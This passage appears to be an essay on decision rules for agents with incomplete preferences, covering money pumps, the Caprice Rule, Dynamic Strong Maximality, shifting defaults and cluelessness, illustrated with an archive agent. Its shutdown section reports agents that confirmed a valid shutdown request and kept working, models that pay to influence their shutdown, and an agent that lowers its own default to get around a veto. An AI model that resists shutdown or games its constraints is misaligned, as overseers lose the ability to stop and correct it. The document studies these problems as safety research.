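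People can also miss gains that are spread over separate decisions. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga gave the example of two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, so anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. Someone who thinks the event's probability could be anything from 10 to 80 per cent can't rank either bet against not betting, and may refuse them one after the other. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, because the first bet is worth taking if the probability is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40 per cent. Elga concludes that people's probabilities should be precise.

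Suppose the archive example has two drives like the original one, and the total value under each reward is the sum of the values for the two drives. Deleting the drafts on the first drive and restoring every version on the second is worth (4, 4) in total. An inertial agent that considers one drive at a time does neither, because R2 blocks the deletion and R1 blocks the restoration. A permissive agent may do one, both or neither.

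### The money-pump argument

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses cases like these to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. A money pump is a series of offers that leads people to pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew all the offers in advance. The exchanges from X to Y to X− are a weak example, because nothing compels the agent to accept both. The exploiter might end up just swapping Y for X.

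Gustafsson gets a stronger example by adding a principle of precaution. Under this principle, an agent should avoid a step that can't lead to anything better than the alternative but could lead to something worse through later choices that are each acceptable. An agent that holds X and foresees the offer of X− should therefore refuse Y, which avoids the first failure. But the same caution makes it lose in a longer series. Suppose it knows it will receive these four offers in order. It can accept only one, and if it refuses them all, it keeps X.

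| Offer | What the agent gets for X | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletion with a worse tool (X−) | (9, −7) |
| 2 | Deletion with an even worse tool | (8, −8) |
| 3 | Restoring every version (Y) | (−6, 10) |
| 4 | Restoring with a worse tool | (−7, 9) |

Gustafsson's reasoning works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, X and (−7, 9) are incomparable, so the agent might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing could therefore lead to (−7, 9), which is worse than Y, and can't lead to anything better than Y. The agent should accept Y.
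3. At offer 2, the choice is in effect between (8, −8) and Y. These are incomparable, so the agent might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could lead to (8, −8), which is worse than X−, and can't lead to anything better than X−. The agent should accept X−.

The agent knowingly gives up a point under each candidate, although it could have kept X by saying no four times.

The most disputed assumption here, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. Gustafsson also assumes that a series of choices is irrational only if something is wrong with one of the choices or with the beliefs and preferences behind them. And a single possible case, however unlikely, is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck.

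An inertial agent would get through this series unharmed. It would keep X at the fourth offer and, knowing this, can refuse the first three. Gustafsson argues that a similar escape, a fixed rule for choosing between unranked options, works only if breaking the rule would itself be irrational, which separability rules out. That may be right about rationality, but a designer needs to know what the agent will do, and nobody can pump an agent that reliably keeps X, even if accepting some other offer would have been just as rational.

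### Judging plans as a whole

Thornley replies to the money pumps that an agent permitted to choose badly is not compelled to. But an agent that picks at random will sometimes choose badly. If it tossed a fair coin at each exchange in the first failure, it would finish with X− one time in four. To avoid this, it needs a rule that takes account of the options it has already turned down and those it could still reach.

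Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule, which forbids the agent from following a sequence of exchanges if another available sequence leads to a result that scores at least as high under every candidate reward and higher under at least one. The agent may follow any sequence the rule doesn't forbid.

In the first failure, the possible results are X, Y and X−. The rule excludes X−, because the agent could have kept X. The agent may still switch to Y, but must then keep it. In the second failure, the possible results are X, Y and X+, and the rule excludes X. The agent must give up X for Y, and may then keep Y or move on to X+. In the case with two drives, the rule excludes leaving both alone, so an agent that leaves the first alone must restore the second.

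Following the rule never forces the agent to choose an option when a better one is available. Suppose the agent gave up X to choose later between plans A and B, and A turns out to be worse than X. The rule bars A and requires B. If B were worse than A, it would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would never have given up X for two worse plans. This argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

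Gustafsson's separability principle rules out this kind of reasoning. Once the agent has exchanged X for Y, the fact that it used to have X shouldn't affect its choice between Y and X−. Thornley answers that designers only need an agent that can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Sticking to a plan is also easier for this agent than for one with cyclic preferences, which would sometimes have to act against a preference. This agent's plan only settles choices that its preferences leave open.

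### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen developed the same idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality and proved that it works. At each point, the agent goes through the plans still available in two steps:

1. It discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan exactly as good as one it has just discarded.
2. From the rest, it discards any plan that was worse than some alternative at an earlier point.

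Step 2 prevents the first failure. When the agent holds Y and someone offers X−, both options pass step 1 because they are incomparable. But on Monday, the plan that ends in X− was worse than keeping X, so step 2 removes X−. In the second failure, step 1 already removes keeping X on Monday because a better plan, which leads to X+, is available.

Petersen proves that the agent may continue with a plan at a later point exactly when the plan was permissible at the start. The agent therefore never has to abandon a permissible plan and never ends up following an impermissible one. When chance plays no role, it can reach every result that no other available result beats, and only those.

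The theorem requires that if a chain of options starts at A and each is at least as good as the next, the last is not strictly preferred to A. This rules out some cycles without requiring the preferences to be transitive. When chance is involved, the theorem also assumes that the agent values a plan by averaging over what might happen, that its preferences stay the same along the way, and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A version of the rule that works backwards from the end, as in Gustafsson's argument, doesn't need the last assumption. Unanimity over a fixed list of rewards satisfies the condition on cycles, but an agent that adds or drops candidate rewards during the week violates the assumption that its preferences stay the same.

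Petersen calls an agent that follows the rule invulnerable, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. But an invulnerable agent isn't necessarily cautious, since it may exchange X for Y in either failure and stop there, which loses 16 points under R1. Neither repair gives the starting plan special protection.

A designer who wants that protection could apply inertia to whole plans instead of single steps. The agent would leave its starting point only for a plan whose final result scores higher than the starting point under every candidate reward. It would then finish the plan even if one of the steps scored worse under some candidate. The table compares the rules.

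| How the agent chooses | Offered Y for X, then X− for Y | Offered Y for X, then X+ for Y | Two drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, one step at a time | X, Y or X− | X, Y or X+ | Either, both or neither |
| Inertial, one step at a time | X | X | Neither |
| Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality | X or Y | Y or X+ | Either or both |
| Inertia applied to whole plans | X | X+ | Both |

Whole-plan inertia does best in all three cases, but it relies on the second offer arriving. If the agent gives up X and nobody then offers X+, it is left with Y. Wentworth made this objection to the Caprice Rule, arguing that real agents seldom know in advance which exchanges will be available and that this problem doesn't show up in small decision trees.

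Thornley responds by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. Let q be the probability that someone offers X+ to an agent holding Y. Giving up X is then worth 17q − 6 under R1 and 10 − 15q under R2. Under R2 this is better than X for every value of q, but under R1 it is better only if q is above 16/17, or about 94 per cent. Below that, an agent applying inertia to whole plans keeps X and the Caprice Rule permits either choice, but both results are reliable only if the estimate of q is accurate.

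### Candidates that trade their vetoes

The committee in *Why Subagents?*, whose members can each veto a change, misses the same gains as the inertial agent. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members would do better by trading away some of their vetoes.

In their example, two people share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first likes anchovy more than either and the second likes it less than either. The second blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy and the first blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that each will sometimes allow the change they would otherwise block. If they set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is that they get mushroom less often and pepperoni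 more often.

The same deal works in the archive. Suppose the agent looks after 100 drives and has plan X for 60 of them and plan Y for 40. During the week it will be able to exchange X for Y on 30 drives and Y for X+ on 20, with at most one offer per drive. With both candidates' vetoes in force, no plans change. Under the deal, R2's veto is waived for all 20 exchanges of Y for X+, and R1's veto is waived for a randomly chosen 20 of the 30 exchanges of X for Y. The agent finishes with X on 40 drives, Y on 40 and X+ on 20. As many drives have plan Y as before, and 20 have in effect moved from X to X+, so the total rises by 20 points under each candidate. The number of exchanges has to be the same in both directions, because if all 30 exchanges of X for Y went ahead, the total under R1 would fall by 140 points overall.

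Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third, as with X+, X and Y. When no such trio exists, the options can be sorted into groups from worst to best, with no preference within a group, and a single utility function can describe the agent. They conclude that an agent able to make binding commitments has an incentive to complete its preferences.

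This would undo the protection a designer wanted from inertia. Under the deal, the agent restores every version on 20 drives where it had planned to delete the drafts, and each exchange lowers the R1 score by 16 points. The deal raises the R1 score only in total. If the people who use those 20 drives are not the people who benefit elsewhere, the total may not be what the developers care about.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and point out several gaps in it. The committee members look ahead when they make the deal but ignore the future when they vote on an exchange, which is strange in a single agent. This combination makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent in advance. The argument also requires the members to expect the same offers. If they disagree about how often each exchange will come up, there may be no probabilities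 that suit both, although they might then gain by betting with each other.

Thornley objects that the argument considers only agents that vote on one exchange at a time. An agent that looks ahead and follows the Caprice Rule already goes from X to X+ when it knows the route is open, so it gains nothing from the deal. A short-sighted agent doesn't know it is missing anything, so it has no motive to change. On this view, the argument describes a change that a far-sighted designer could make to a short-sighted agent but doesn't have to.

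Even a far-sighted designer may gain nothing by completing the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent will face one of two equally likely situations. In one, it has to take Y to reach X+, and in the other, X to reach an improved version of Y. If it chooses X with probability p, it misses a gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50 per cent whatever p is. Completing the preferences helps only if some opportunities are more common than others.

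I find Thornley's objection convincing for an agent designed by hand. It is less reassuring for a trained agent, because training may reward whatever raises the total, and so could complete the agent's preferences without anyone choosing that. Thornley acknowledges this possible obstacle. He also concedes that an agent with no preference between two options has no reason to object to acquiring one, so it may do nothing to keep its preferences incomplete.

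### How past choices narrow later ones

The Caprice Rule can make an agent look as if its preferences were becoming complete. Once the agent has given up X for Y, it must always refuse X−, just as it would if it preferred Y to X−. Wentworth suggests that the rule therefore completes the agent's preferences one decision at a time. Thornley agrees that the rule moves the agent toward completeness but points out that the process might take a very long time or never finish, because turning down an option rules out only options worse than that one.

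Petersen calls this narrowing "trammelling" and argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows all its future choices. An agent that chooses between plans at the start may pick any plan that no other plan beats. Its later choices are then predictable only because it is following the plan it picked. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can see which it will reach, but this doesn't mean that it preferred that one all along.

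The test that separates unranked options from tied ones still works on such an agent. If the agent may pick either X+ or Y, it may still pick X+ after a small improvement to Y.

Wentworth remains unconvinced, because an agent that fixes its plan at the start behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. He argues that safety depends on how the agent behaves while it carries out the plan, so it doesn't help that the agent could have picked another one. This seems right for the archive. If the agent has settled on deletion, it doesn't help the developers to know that on Monday it might have settled on restoring.

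Narrowing does occur when offers arrive that the agent hadn't foreseen. If it took Y in a choice between X and Y and is then unexpectedly offered X−, it must refuse because it has already turned down X. Petersen proves a limit on this narrowing for options that divide into groups, where the agent can rank any two options within a group but none across groups. However many unforeseen offers arrive, the agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

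Candidate rewards usually don't divide options in this way. An option worth (12, 2) is better than both X and the compromise Z, which is worth (1, 1), but X and Z are incomparable. All three options would have to belong to the same group, so Petersen's limit doesn't apply to the archive.

The designer also wants some narrowing of the agent's choices. The history that makes the agent refuse X− also protects it from the first failure. An agent that forgot what it had turned down would keep all its freedom, but it could lose a point every time someone repeated the offers.

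### When the result depends on chance

The 94 per cent threshold for giving up X came from comparing expected values. An agent could instead compare only the possible outcomes. If it gives up X for Y, it will finish with either X+, which is better than X, or Y, which isn't worse than X. This reasoning favours the exchange even if the chance that anyone offers X+ is only 1 per cent. But at that chance the exchange is worth (−5.83, 9.85), a very large loss under R1.

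Francis and Gustafsson show that the bolder reasoning can't be right in general. It relies on the principle that one gamble is better than another if it sometimes leads to a better result and never to a worse one, where an incomparable result doesn't count as worse. Consider three gambles on three equally likely events:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X+ | Y | X |
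| G2 | X | X+ | Y |
| G3 | Y | X | X+ |

G1 is better than G2 if event 1 happens, and their results are incomparable otherwise, so the principle ranks G1 above G2. By the same reasoning, it ranks G2 above G3 and G3 above G1, which makes the ranking circular. Comparing expected values avoids this because all three gambles have the same expected value under each reward.

A weaker version of the principle is more tempting. It says only that an agent needn't prefer one gamble to another if, whatever happens, the first won't lead to a better result than the second. This conflicts with expected values in a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010, known as opaque sweetening. In the archive version, Y+ is an improved form of restoring, and a fair coin decides which plan the agent carries out:

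| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | X (10, −6) | Y (−6, 10) | (2, 2) |
| Sweetened | Y+ (−5, 11) | X+ (11, −5) | (3, 3) |

The sweetened gamble gives the agent the same chances of deleting and restoring, with a better tool in each case. Both candidate rewards assign this gamble a higher expected value than the original. Yet it yields Y+ instead of X if the coin lands heads, and X+ instead of Y if it lands tails, and the options in each pair are incomparable. The agent knows that it won't prefer the sweetened result once it sees the coin, so it isn't obvious that it should prefer the sweetened gamble now.

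Francis and Gustafsson argue that it should. Their reasoning uses an apple and an orange, which the chooser can't compare, and some poison, which is worse than either in every respect. Someone who faces a fair coin toss between the apple and the poison shouldn't care which of them goes with heads. The same is true of the orange and the poison. They then extend this to the two fruits:

1. Take a gamble on three equally likely events that gives the apple, the orange and the poison, in that order.
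2. Swap the apple with the poison, then the poison with the orange, and then the poison with the apple. The order is now orange, apple, poison.
3. Each swap exchanges the poison with a fruit, so the chooser should be indifferent to it and, by transitivity, to all three together.
4. The third event gives the poison both before and after. If the chooser ignores it, what remains is a fair gamble between the two fruits, with the fruits swapped.

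So the chooser shouldn't mind which fruit goes with heads either. In the archive, the agent should be indifferent between the original gamble and one that gives Y on heads and X on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than this reversed gamble whichever way the coin lands, so it must also be better than the original.

The argument assumes that a chooser can ignore events in which two gambles have the same result. Someone could reject that assumption. They could also reject the claim about the poison, but Francis and Gustafsson think this would mean giving up almost all reasoning with probabilities.

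Every candidate reward gives the sweetened gamble a higher expected value, so the archive agent needs no new rule to rank it higher. But as with the earlier coin toss between X and Y, an inertial agent will accept the exchange only if it receives the offer before seeing the result.

### Removing a motive to resist shutdown

Thornley instead uses incomparability to stop agents from resisting shutdown. Some agents already keep working after a valid request to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests at ten points in coding and computer tasks and gave seven models a tool for checking whether a request was genuine. Some agents confirmed that it was but carried on, explaining that they were giving priority to unfinished work.

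Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent can still strongly prefer one outcome to another if it runs equally long in both.

Suppose an agent expects to earn 4 points if people shut it down early and 10 if they shut it down late, and each is equally likely. It can give up 1 point to disable the off switch, which raises the chance of late shutdown to 90 per cent. An agent that maximises expected points disables the switch, because it expects 8.4 points from doing so and 7 from leaving the switch alone. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for early shutdown and for late shutdown. Disabling the switch leaves it with one point less in each case, so it leaves the switch alone.

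Thornley wants the missing preference between running and shutdown to leave the agent with no reason to give anything up for one over the other. Inertia would instead make the missing preference block a change from the default. If running were the default, the agent would keep running even when someone asked it to stop.

Wentworth worries that an agent that plans ahead might settle on a plan in which it keeps running and then defend that plan against anyone who tries to stop it. Petersen agrees that Dynamic Strong Maximality alone wouldn't prevent this, and relies on the further conditions in Thornley's proposal to do so.

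To train such agents, developers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and keep them from observing or remembering which lengths they chose before. The agents then do best by choosing lengths at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents learned to be "neutral", meaning they varied the length, and "useful", meaning they did well at each length.

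Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement-learning agents and two small language models with about 8 billion parameters each. Depending on the training algorithm, the reinforcement-learning agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward. The language models also faced a new kind of test, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

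| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Judging by the last column, the training seems to have removed most of the consistent preference for influencing shutdown. But people couldn't rely on a model to stop if it still gives something up to influence shutdown 23 or 30 per cent of the time.

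The training can also make an agent achieve less. The measure of usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that an agent can therefore get a perfect score while passing up most of the coins. Suppose it can live for two steps and collect 1 coin, or press a button to live for five steps and collect 100. A fully neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, whereas an ordinary agent always presses it and collects 100. The gap grows without limit as the longer life becomes more rewarding. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

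## Open-ended environments: new options, new candidates and a moving default

Judging whole plans works best when the agent can list its future choices, which an agent in use for years can't do. New tools give it more options, people store kinds of files that weren't in any training archive, and the drive changes while the agent waits. Under inertia, the agent is more likely to find an improvement on the default when it has more options, and less likely when there are more candidate rewards.

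### How often a unanimous improvement turns up

Suppose each of k candidates ranks any given option above the default with probability one half, independently of the others. An option then passes inertia's test with probability 1/2^k, so a menu of n options contains n/2^k unanimous improvements on average. Each extra candidate halves that average. With 1,000 options and 10 candidates, the average is about 0.98, and the chance of finding at least one improvement is about 62 per cent. With 20 candidates, the average falls to about 0.001, and an agent would need about 727,000 options for an even chance of finding one.

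Real candidate rewards are not independent, because they all fit the same training data and tend to agree about options that resemble it. Suppose the candidates all agree on one option in five, are equally likely to rank it above or below the default, and rank the other options independently. With 20 candidates, a menu of 1,000 options then contains about 100 unanimous improvements. Nearly all of these come from the fifth of the menu where the candidates always agree, so the agent chooses familiar options and avoids the rest. Some of that agreement may come from shared errors.

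Correlation can also work against the agent. If one candidate dislikes whatever another likes, no menu is long enough to contain an improvement.

Designing options as compromises helps more than adding options at random. The archive's option Z (index the drafts and remove exact duplicates) passes because it has some benefit under each candidate reward. If careful design raises the chance that an option is an improvement under any given candidate to 90 per cent, about one designed option in eight will be an improvement under all 20. Ten designed options would then yield 1.2 such improvements on average, over a thousand times as many as 1,000 random options.

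Lotteries help even more. Suppose each option's value under each candidate is drawn independently, with a gain over the default as likely as a loss of the same size. Then the chance that some lottery over n options beats the default under all k candidates equals the chance of at least k heads in n + k − 1 tosses of a fair coin, by a counting argument from geometry. With 20 candidates, 20 options are enough for an even chance. But these lotteries are larger versions of the coin toss between deleting the drafts and restoring every version, so a designer who distrusts that toss would have to forbid them too.

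### Paralysis and arbitrariness

The table uses the same model to show how many options each permissive rule allows on average, leaving out mixtures of candidates and lotteries over options. Each candidate ranks 1,000 options in its own random order and places about half of them above the default.

| Candidates | Inertia (improvements on the default) | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
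| 2 | 250 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 10 | 765 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 20 | 999 |

With 20 candidate rewards, inertia almost always keeps the agent where it is, while maximality rules out only about one option in 1,000. E-admissibility looks more selective, but it permits the option that each candidate scores highest, and on average about half of the other candidates score that option below the default.

New situations make the list of candidate rewards longer. Suppose people start attaching comments to their drafts, which never happened in training. Each existing candidate then splits into two versions, one that assigns comments positive value and one that assigns them negative value. Five new features of this kind turn one candidate into 32 versions. If each version gives these features enough weight, inertia blocks any act that changes one of them, because the change is a loss under some versions.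 Acts that leave all five features alone pass or fail as before.

That caution seems sensible on a drive with one or two new features. But in a very unfamiliar environment, almost every useful act changes something that training never varied. The permissive rules have the opposite problem, since with the same versions they can allow either deleting every comment or filling the drive with copies of them.

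### When the reference moves

If each state is better than the last under every candidate, the final state is better than the first, however long the chain. This guarantee requires the default to keep its value between steps. It can fail when the agent resets the default at each step to whatever would happen if it now did nothing.

For one candidate, let v_t be the value of the state after step t, and let b_t be the value that the state would have had if the agent had done nothing at that step. Over T steps,

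v_T − v_0 = Σ(v_t − b_t) + Σ(b_t − v_{t−1}).

Inertia requires each act to beat inaction, so every v_t − b_t is positive. It does not limit b_t − v_{t−1}, the change that inaction would bring. Suppose that under every candidate, value falls by 3 per step if the agent does nothing and by 2 if it takes some available act. The act is better than inaction under every candidate, so inertia permits it each time. After five steps, the gains over inaction total 5 and the losses from inaction total 15, which leaves a net loss of 10 under every candidate.

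Whether the agent has done badly depends on what caused the losses. If the drive was deteriorating anyway, doing nothing throughout would have lost 15, and the agent has saved 5. If the agent's own earlier work started the deterioration, doing nothing from the beginning would have avoided any loss. In both cases, the acts pass the step-by-step test but fail when compared with a reference fixed at the starting value of 0.

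A forecast of how the drive would have developed without the agent distinguishes the two cases. However, it lets the agent offset new harms with old benefits, and it becomes less reliable the longer the agent runs.

### How an agent can lower its own default

Resetting the reference also lets an agent get around a veto. Suppose the agent finds an option V that indexes the drafts, as Z does, and also turns on a syncing service. The service makes the index slightly more useful this week, so V is worth (1.1, 1.1), compared with (1, 1) for Z. Next week the service will fill the drive with copies unless someone stops it.

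By this week's values, V beats both D (leaving the drive alone) and Z under both rewards, so inertia requires the agent to choose V. Next week, doing nothing is worth (−8, −8), so inertia permits deleting the drafts, which is worth (10, −6) and therefore better under both rewards. If the agent deletes them, its total over the two weeks is (11.1, −4.9). R2 ("every file findable") would have ruled out deletion in the first week, but it no longer does, because doing nothing has become worse.

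No one has to design the agent to do this. If training reinforces whatever leads to a high total under R1 ("fewer files"), it will favour V over Z, because V allows later deletion.

Scoring V by everything that follows from it closes the gap. R2 then gives V a score of −4.9, which blocks it, if the agent correctly predicts its own later choices. Developers could instead compare next week's deletion with the value D had before the agent turned the service on. Deletion then fails by 6 under R2, but someone must work out which changes the agent caused.

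### A default that decays by itself

Political theorists have argued about decaying defaults for decades. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter "The Rule of Unanimity" argues that requiring everyone's consent reduces a person's net external costs (those imposed by other people's actions) to zero, because anyone can refuse a collective decision that would impose them.

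Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, replies that people can't avoid one another's authority in this way. When they disagree, keeping the present policy is also a decision, and somebody has to live with it against their will. Rae's analysis depends on cases where private individuals do harm while government policy stays the same. Under a unanimity rule, an owner can refuse to give up a twenty-seventh fur coat while somebody else's sick child goes hungry.

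The argument becomes stronger when an unchanged policy loses value as its surroundings change, sometimes called utility drift. A veto protects against new decisions but not against drift. Suppose Z is unavailable and the drafts become harder to search each month, so D loses 1 per month under R2 and nothing under R1. Restoring every version (Y) would solve the problem, but it is blocked because it is worth −6 under R1, where D is worth 0. After six months D is worth (0, −6), the same under R2 as deleting the drafts. After seven months it is worth (0, −7), so deletion, at (10, −6), is better under both R1 and R2.

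The drift therefore removes R2's veto over deletion but leaves R1's veto over restoring in place.

Anyone who controls the timing of proposals can take advantage of this. Callander and Martin's *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (2016) shows that decay creates pressure to legislate, which the current agenda setter can exploit. An agent that writes its own menu could wait seven months before proposing deletion, or leave Z off the menu until then. Their later *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (2025) adds that the minority party may obstruct a remedy for electoral advantage, so decay can persist even though everyone would be better off without it.

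Munger and Vanberg (2021) defend Buchanan's view in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*. They concede that the objection is serious, but argue that critics who reject the status quo's special position need a "measuring stick" for judging it and any changes to it. Buchanan doubted that such a standard exists independently of people's agreement. The archive agent faces the same difficulty. Its candidates disagree about which defaults are tolerable, so a person has to decide when the default needs replacing.

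### When today's choice becomes tomorrow's default

Resetting the default can also block acts that are better under every candidate. Suppose the drive is nearly full on Monday, and compressing the drafts is worth (2, 1) that day. On Tuesday the drive has plenty of space again, and keeping the drafts compressed is worth (4, −4) compared with unpacking them.

If Monday's choice becomes Tuesday's default, R1 will rule out unpacking the drafts on Tuesday. Compressing them on Monday is therefore worth 1 − 4 = −3 under R2 over the two days, so R2 rules it out, and a gain under both rewards is lost. If the drafts instead return to their unpacked state every night, compression is better under both rewards on Monday, and R2 rules it out only on Tuesday. The two-day totals under R1 and R2 are then (2, 1) instead of (0, 0).

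Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse a general version of this problem. Two voters repeatedly choose between two policies, and their preferences change at random between periods. The current policy stays unless both vote to replace it, and the policy they adopt becomes the next default. Each voter accepts a change only if the immediate gain exceeds a threshold, which depends on what that voter expects to want in future periods when the two disagree. In the archive, R2's expected loss of 4 on Tuesday outweighs its gain of 1 on Monday.

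Voters with almost identical preferences can therefore behave as if they disagreed sharply. If they are patient enough, policy may stop responding to events entirely. With more than two voters, the bias grows with patience, the number of remaining periods, ideological polarisation and the number of votes needed for a change. In some cases with two voters, each would rather let the other decide everything than have both keep their vetoes.

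The same calculation applies to candidate rewards, although they don't bargain, if the agent scores each act by its long-run value and the act then becomes the default. If the agent looks only one day ahead, it removes the gridlock on Monday but leaves the drafts compressed on Tuesday, at a loss of 4 under R2. A fixed default avoids both outcomes. Dziuda and Loeper find that a fixed default also produces higher total welfare under mild conditions, but adding welfare across candidate rewards would require a common scale.

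### Consequences nobody can foresee

When an agent considers effects far enough in the future, it may be unable to tell whether any act is better than its default, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen argues that maximality therefore gives very little guidance to people who care equally about everyone, including those in the distant future. He compares giving to a charity that prevents malaria with giving to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity seems to do far more direct good, but saving lives also affects population and economic growth for centuries, in ways that might be good or bad overall. If these indirect effects could outweigh the direct ones in either direction, neither gift is better under every reasonable probability distribution, and maximality permits both. The forum post *What are your cruxes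 for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces maximality to Amartya Sen's work of 1970 and links to Mogensen's discussion of it.

In the archive example, Z's direct gain over D is 1 under both rewards. Suppose an index also changes how people use the archive for decades, and this effect could be anywhere from −50 to +50 under each reward. Z's total advantage then lies between −49 and 51, so inertia rejects Z. If every pair of options involves similar uncertainty, maximality permits all four options, including D, which it excluded before. Both results stay the same if Z's direct gain is 5 instead of 1.

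Anthony DiGiovanni accepts such results. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he considers whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of a global catastrophe. An open letter for a pause has nearly 34,000 signatures. If it gained another 6,000, that would be some evidence in favour of a pause, but someone who had no idea whether a pause would help overall might still have no idea. *A note against the maximality rule* illustrates this uncertainty with a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 that a pause would reduce the risk. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the expected value of a pause ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, and maximality permits both pausing and not pausing.

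DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the argument to possibilities that nobody has thought of. Calculating an ordinary expected value requires a complete list of outcomes, which people deciding about the far future don't have. He proposes an "unawareness-inclusive" expected value that includes the missing outcomes, and argues that it is too indeterminate for comparing strategies. He doesn't think intuition can settle the comparison either, because there is little reason to think it gives the unknown outcomes the right weight.

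He thinks that, instead of choosing at random, people can rule out options by their total consequences as far as the evidence allows, then turn to other reasons, such as a duty to address present atrocities, or spend more time thinking about how to decide. Inertia could be another way to choose among the options that remain. But leaving things alone also has distant consequences that are just as hard to foresee, so cluelessness by itself gives the agent no reason to favour the default.

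Several replies question how far the argument should extend. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates decisions that people understand well enough to trust their best guess from those on which they should suspend judgment. DiGiovanni recognises some form of this problem. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that cluelessness is a serious challenge but rejects judging each act by its expected effect on all welfare. It suggests starting from the reasons for and against the particular act.

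Jesse Clifton and others have proposed "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects one can't assess and deciding by the rest. For Z, this would mean ignoring the decades of changed use and counting the direct gain of 1. The difficulty is deciding how to divide up the effects. Suppose another way of indexing the drive has these consequences under every candidate:

| | This year | Later years |
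|---|---:|---:|
| Archive staff | −3 | 0 |
| Outside researchers | +4 | Could be very good or very bad |

If the agent divides the effects by time, it sets aside the later years and counts a gain of 1 this year, so it builds the index. If it divides them by group, it sets aside the outside researchers and counts a loss of 3 for the staff, so it doesn't. DiGiovanni objects that bracketing therefore gives little guidance unless someone can show that one way of dividing the effects is better than the others.

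### Limited horizons and reversible steps

A designer, unlike an impartial altruist, can tell the agent to ignore distant effects. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, another reply to DiGiovanni, uses "total expected value" for a measure that counts every consequence, however remote. An agent with a limited horizon counts consequences only up to a certain date. Suppose Z gains 1 immediately and each later year could add or subtract up to 0.3. If the agent counts three later years, Z is certain to be an improvement of at least 0.1. With a fourth year, Z could produce a net loss of 0.2, so an agent following inertia rejects it.

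The cut-off therefore determines whether the agent acts, and it can leave out serious harm. An agent that considers only the next three years will find no objection to deleting records that people will need in the fifth. A short horizon is safer for acts that people can still undo once the horizon has passed.

This is a reason to try reversible acts before permanent ones. The agent could hide the drafts for a month instead of deleting them, to see whether anyone searches for them. Hiding them still lowers their value under R2, so full inertia would block the trial. To allow it, the developers would have to check reversible acts against fewer candidates, as in Hill's approach.

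An act also has to be reversible under the decision rule. Unpacking compressed drafts takes a few minutes, but once compression has become the default, R1 blocks unpacking. A trial is safe only if the agent can return to the original default however the candidates rank that move. The agent must also know when it will lose this ability, for example because the backup service erases old copies after 30 days.

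### Review dates

An automatic expiry date gives the agent such a way back. Dziuda and Loeper interpret their fixed default as a "sunset" clause, under which a law ends unless legislators renew it. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 had ten-year limits, and Britain's income tax expires every year and has to be passed again. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) draws a similar lesson from the published version of their paper, that legislators might respond better to economic shocks if they could credibly commit to short-term solutions.

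Political philosophy offers another way to reopen old decisions. Ganghof (2012), in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*, examines Gerald Gaus's theory of justified law, which filters proposals almost as Bewley's rule does. It removes every proposal that everyone ranks below some other proposal, then every proposal that at least one person ranks below having no law on the matter. Gaus concludes that new laws should need more than a simple majority. Ganghof replies that this requirement also protects old laws, even though the state keeps coercing people under them and their effects can change with circumstances. He argues that if a minority may veto new coercion, it should also be able to veto coercion under old laws. He doubts that this second veto would make a stable institution, and uses it mainly to test whether Gaus's argument is consistent.

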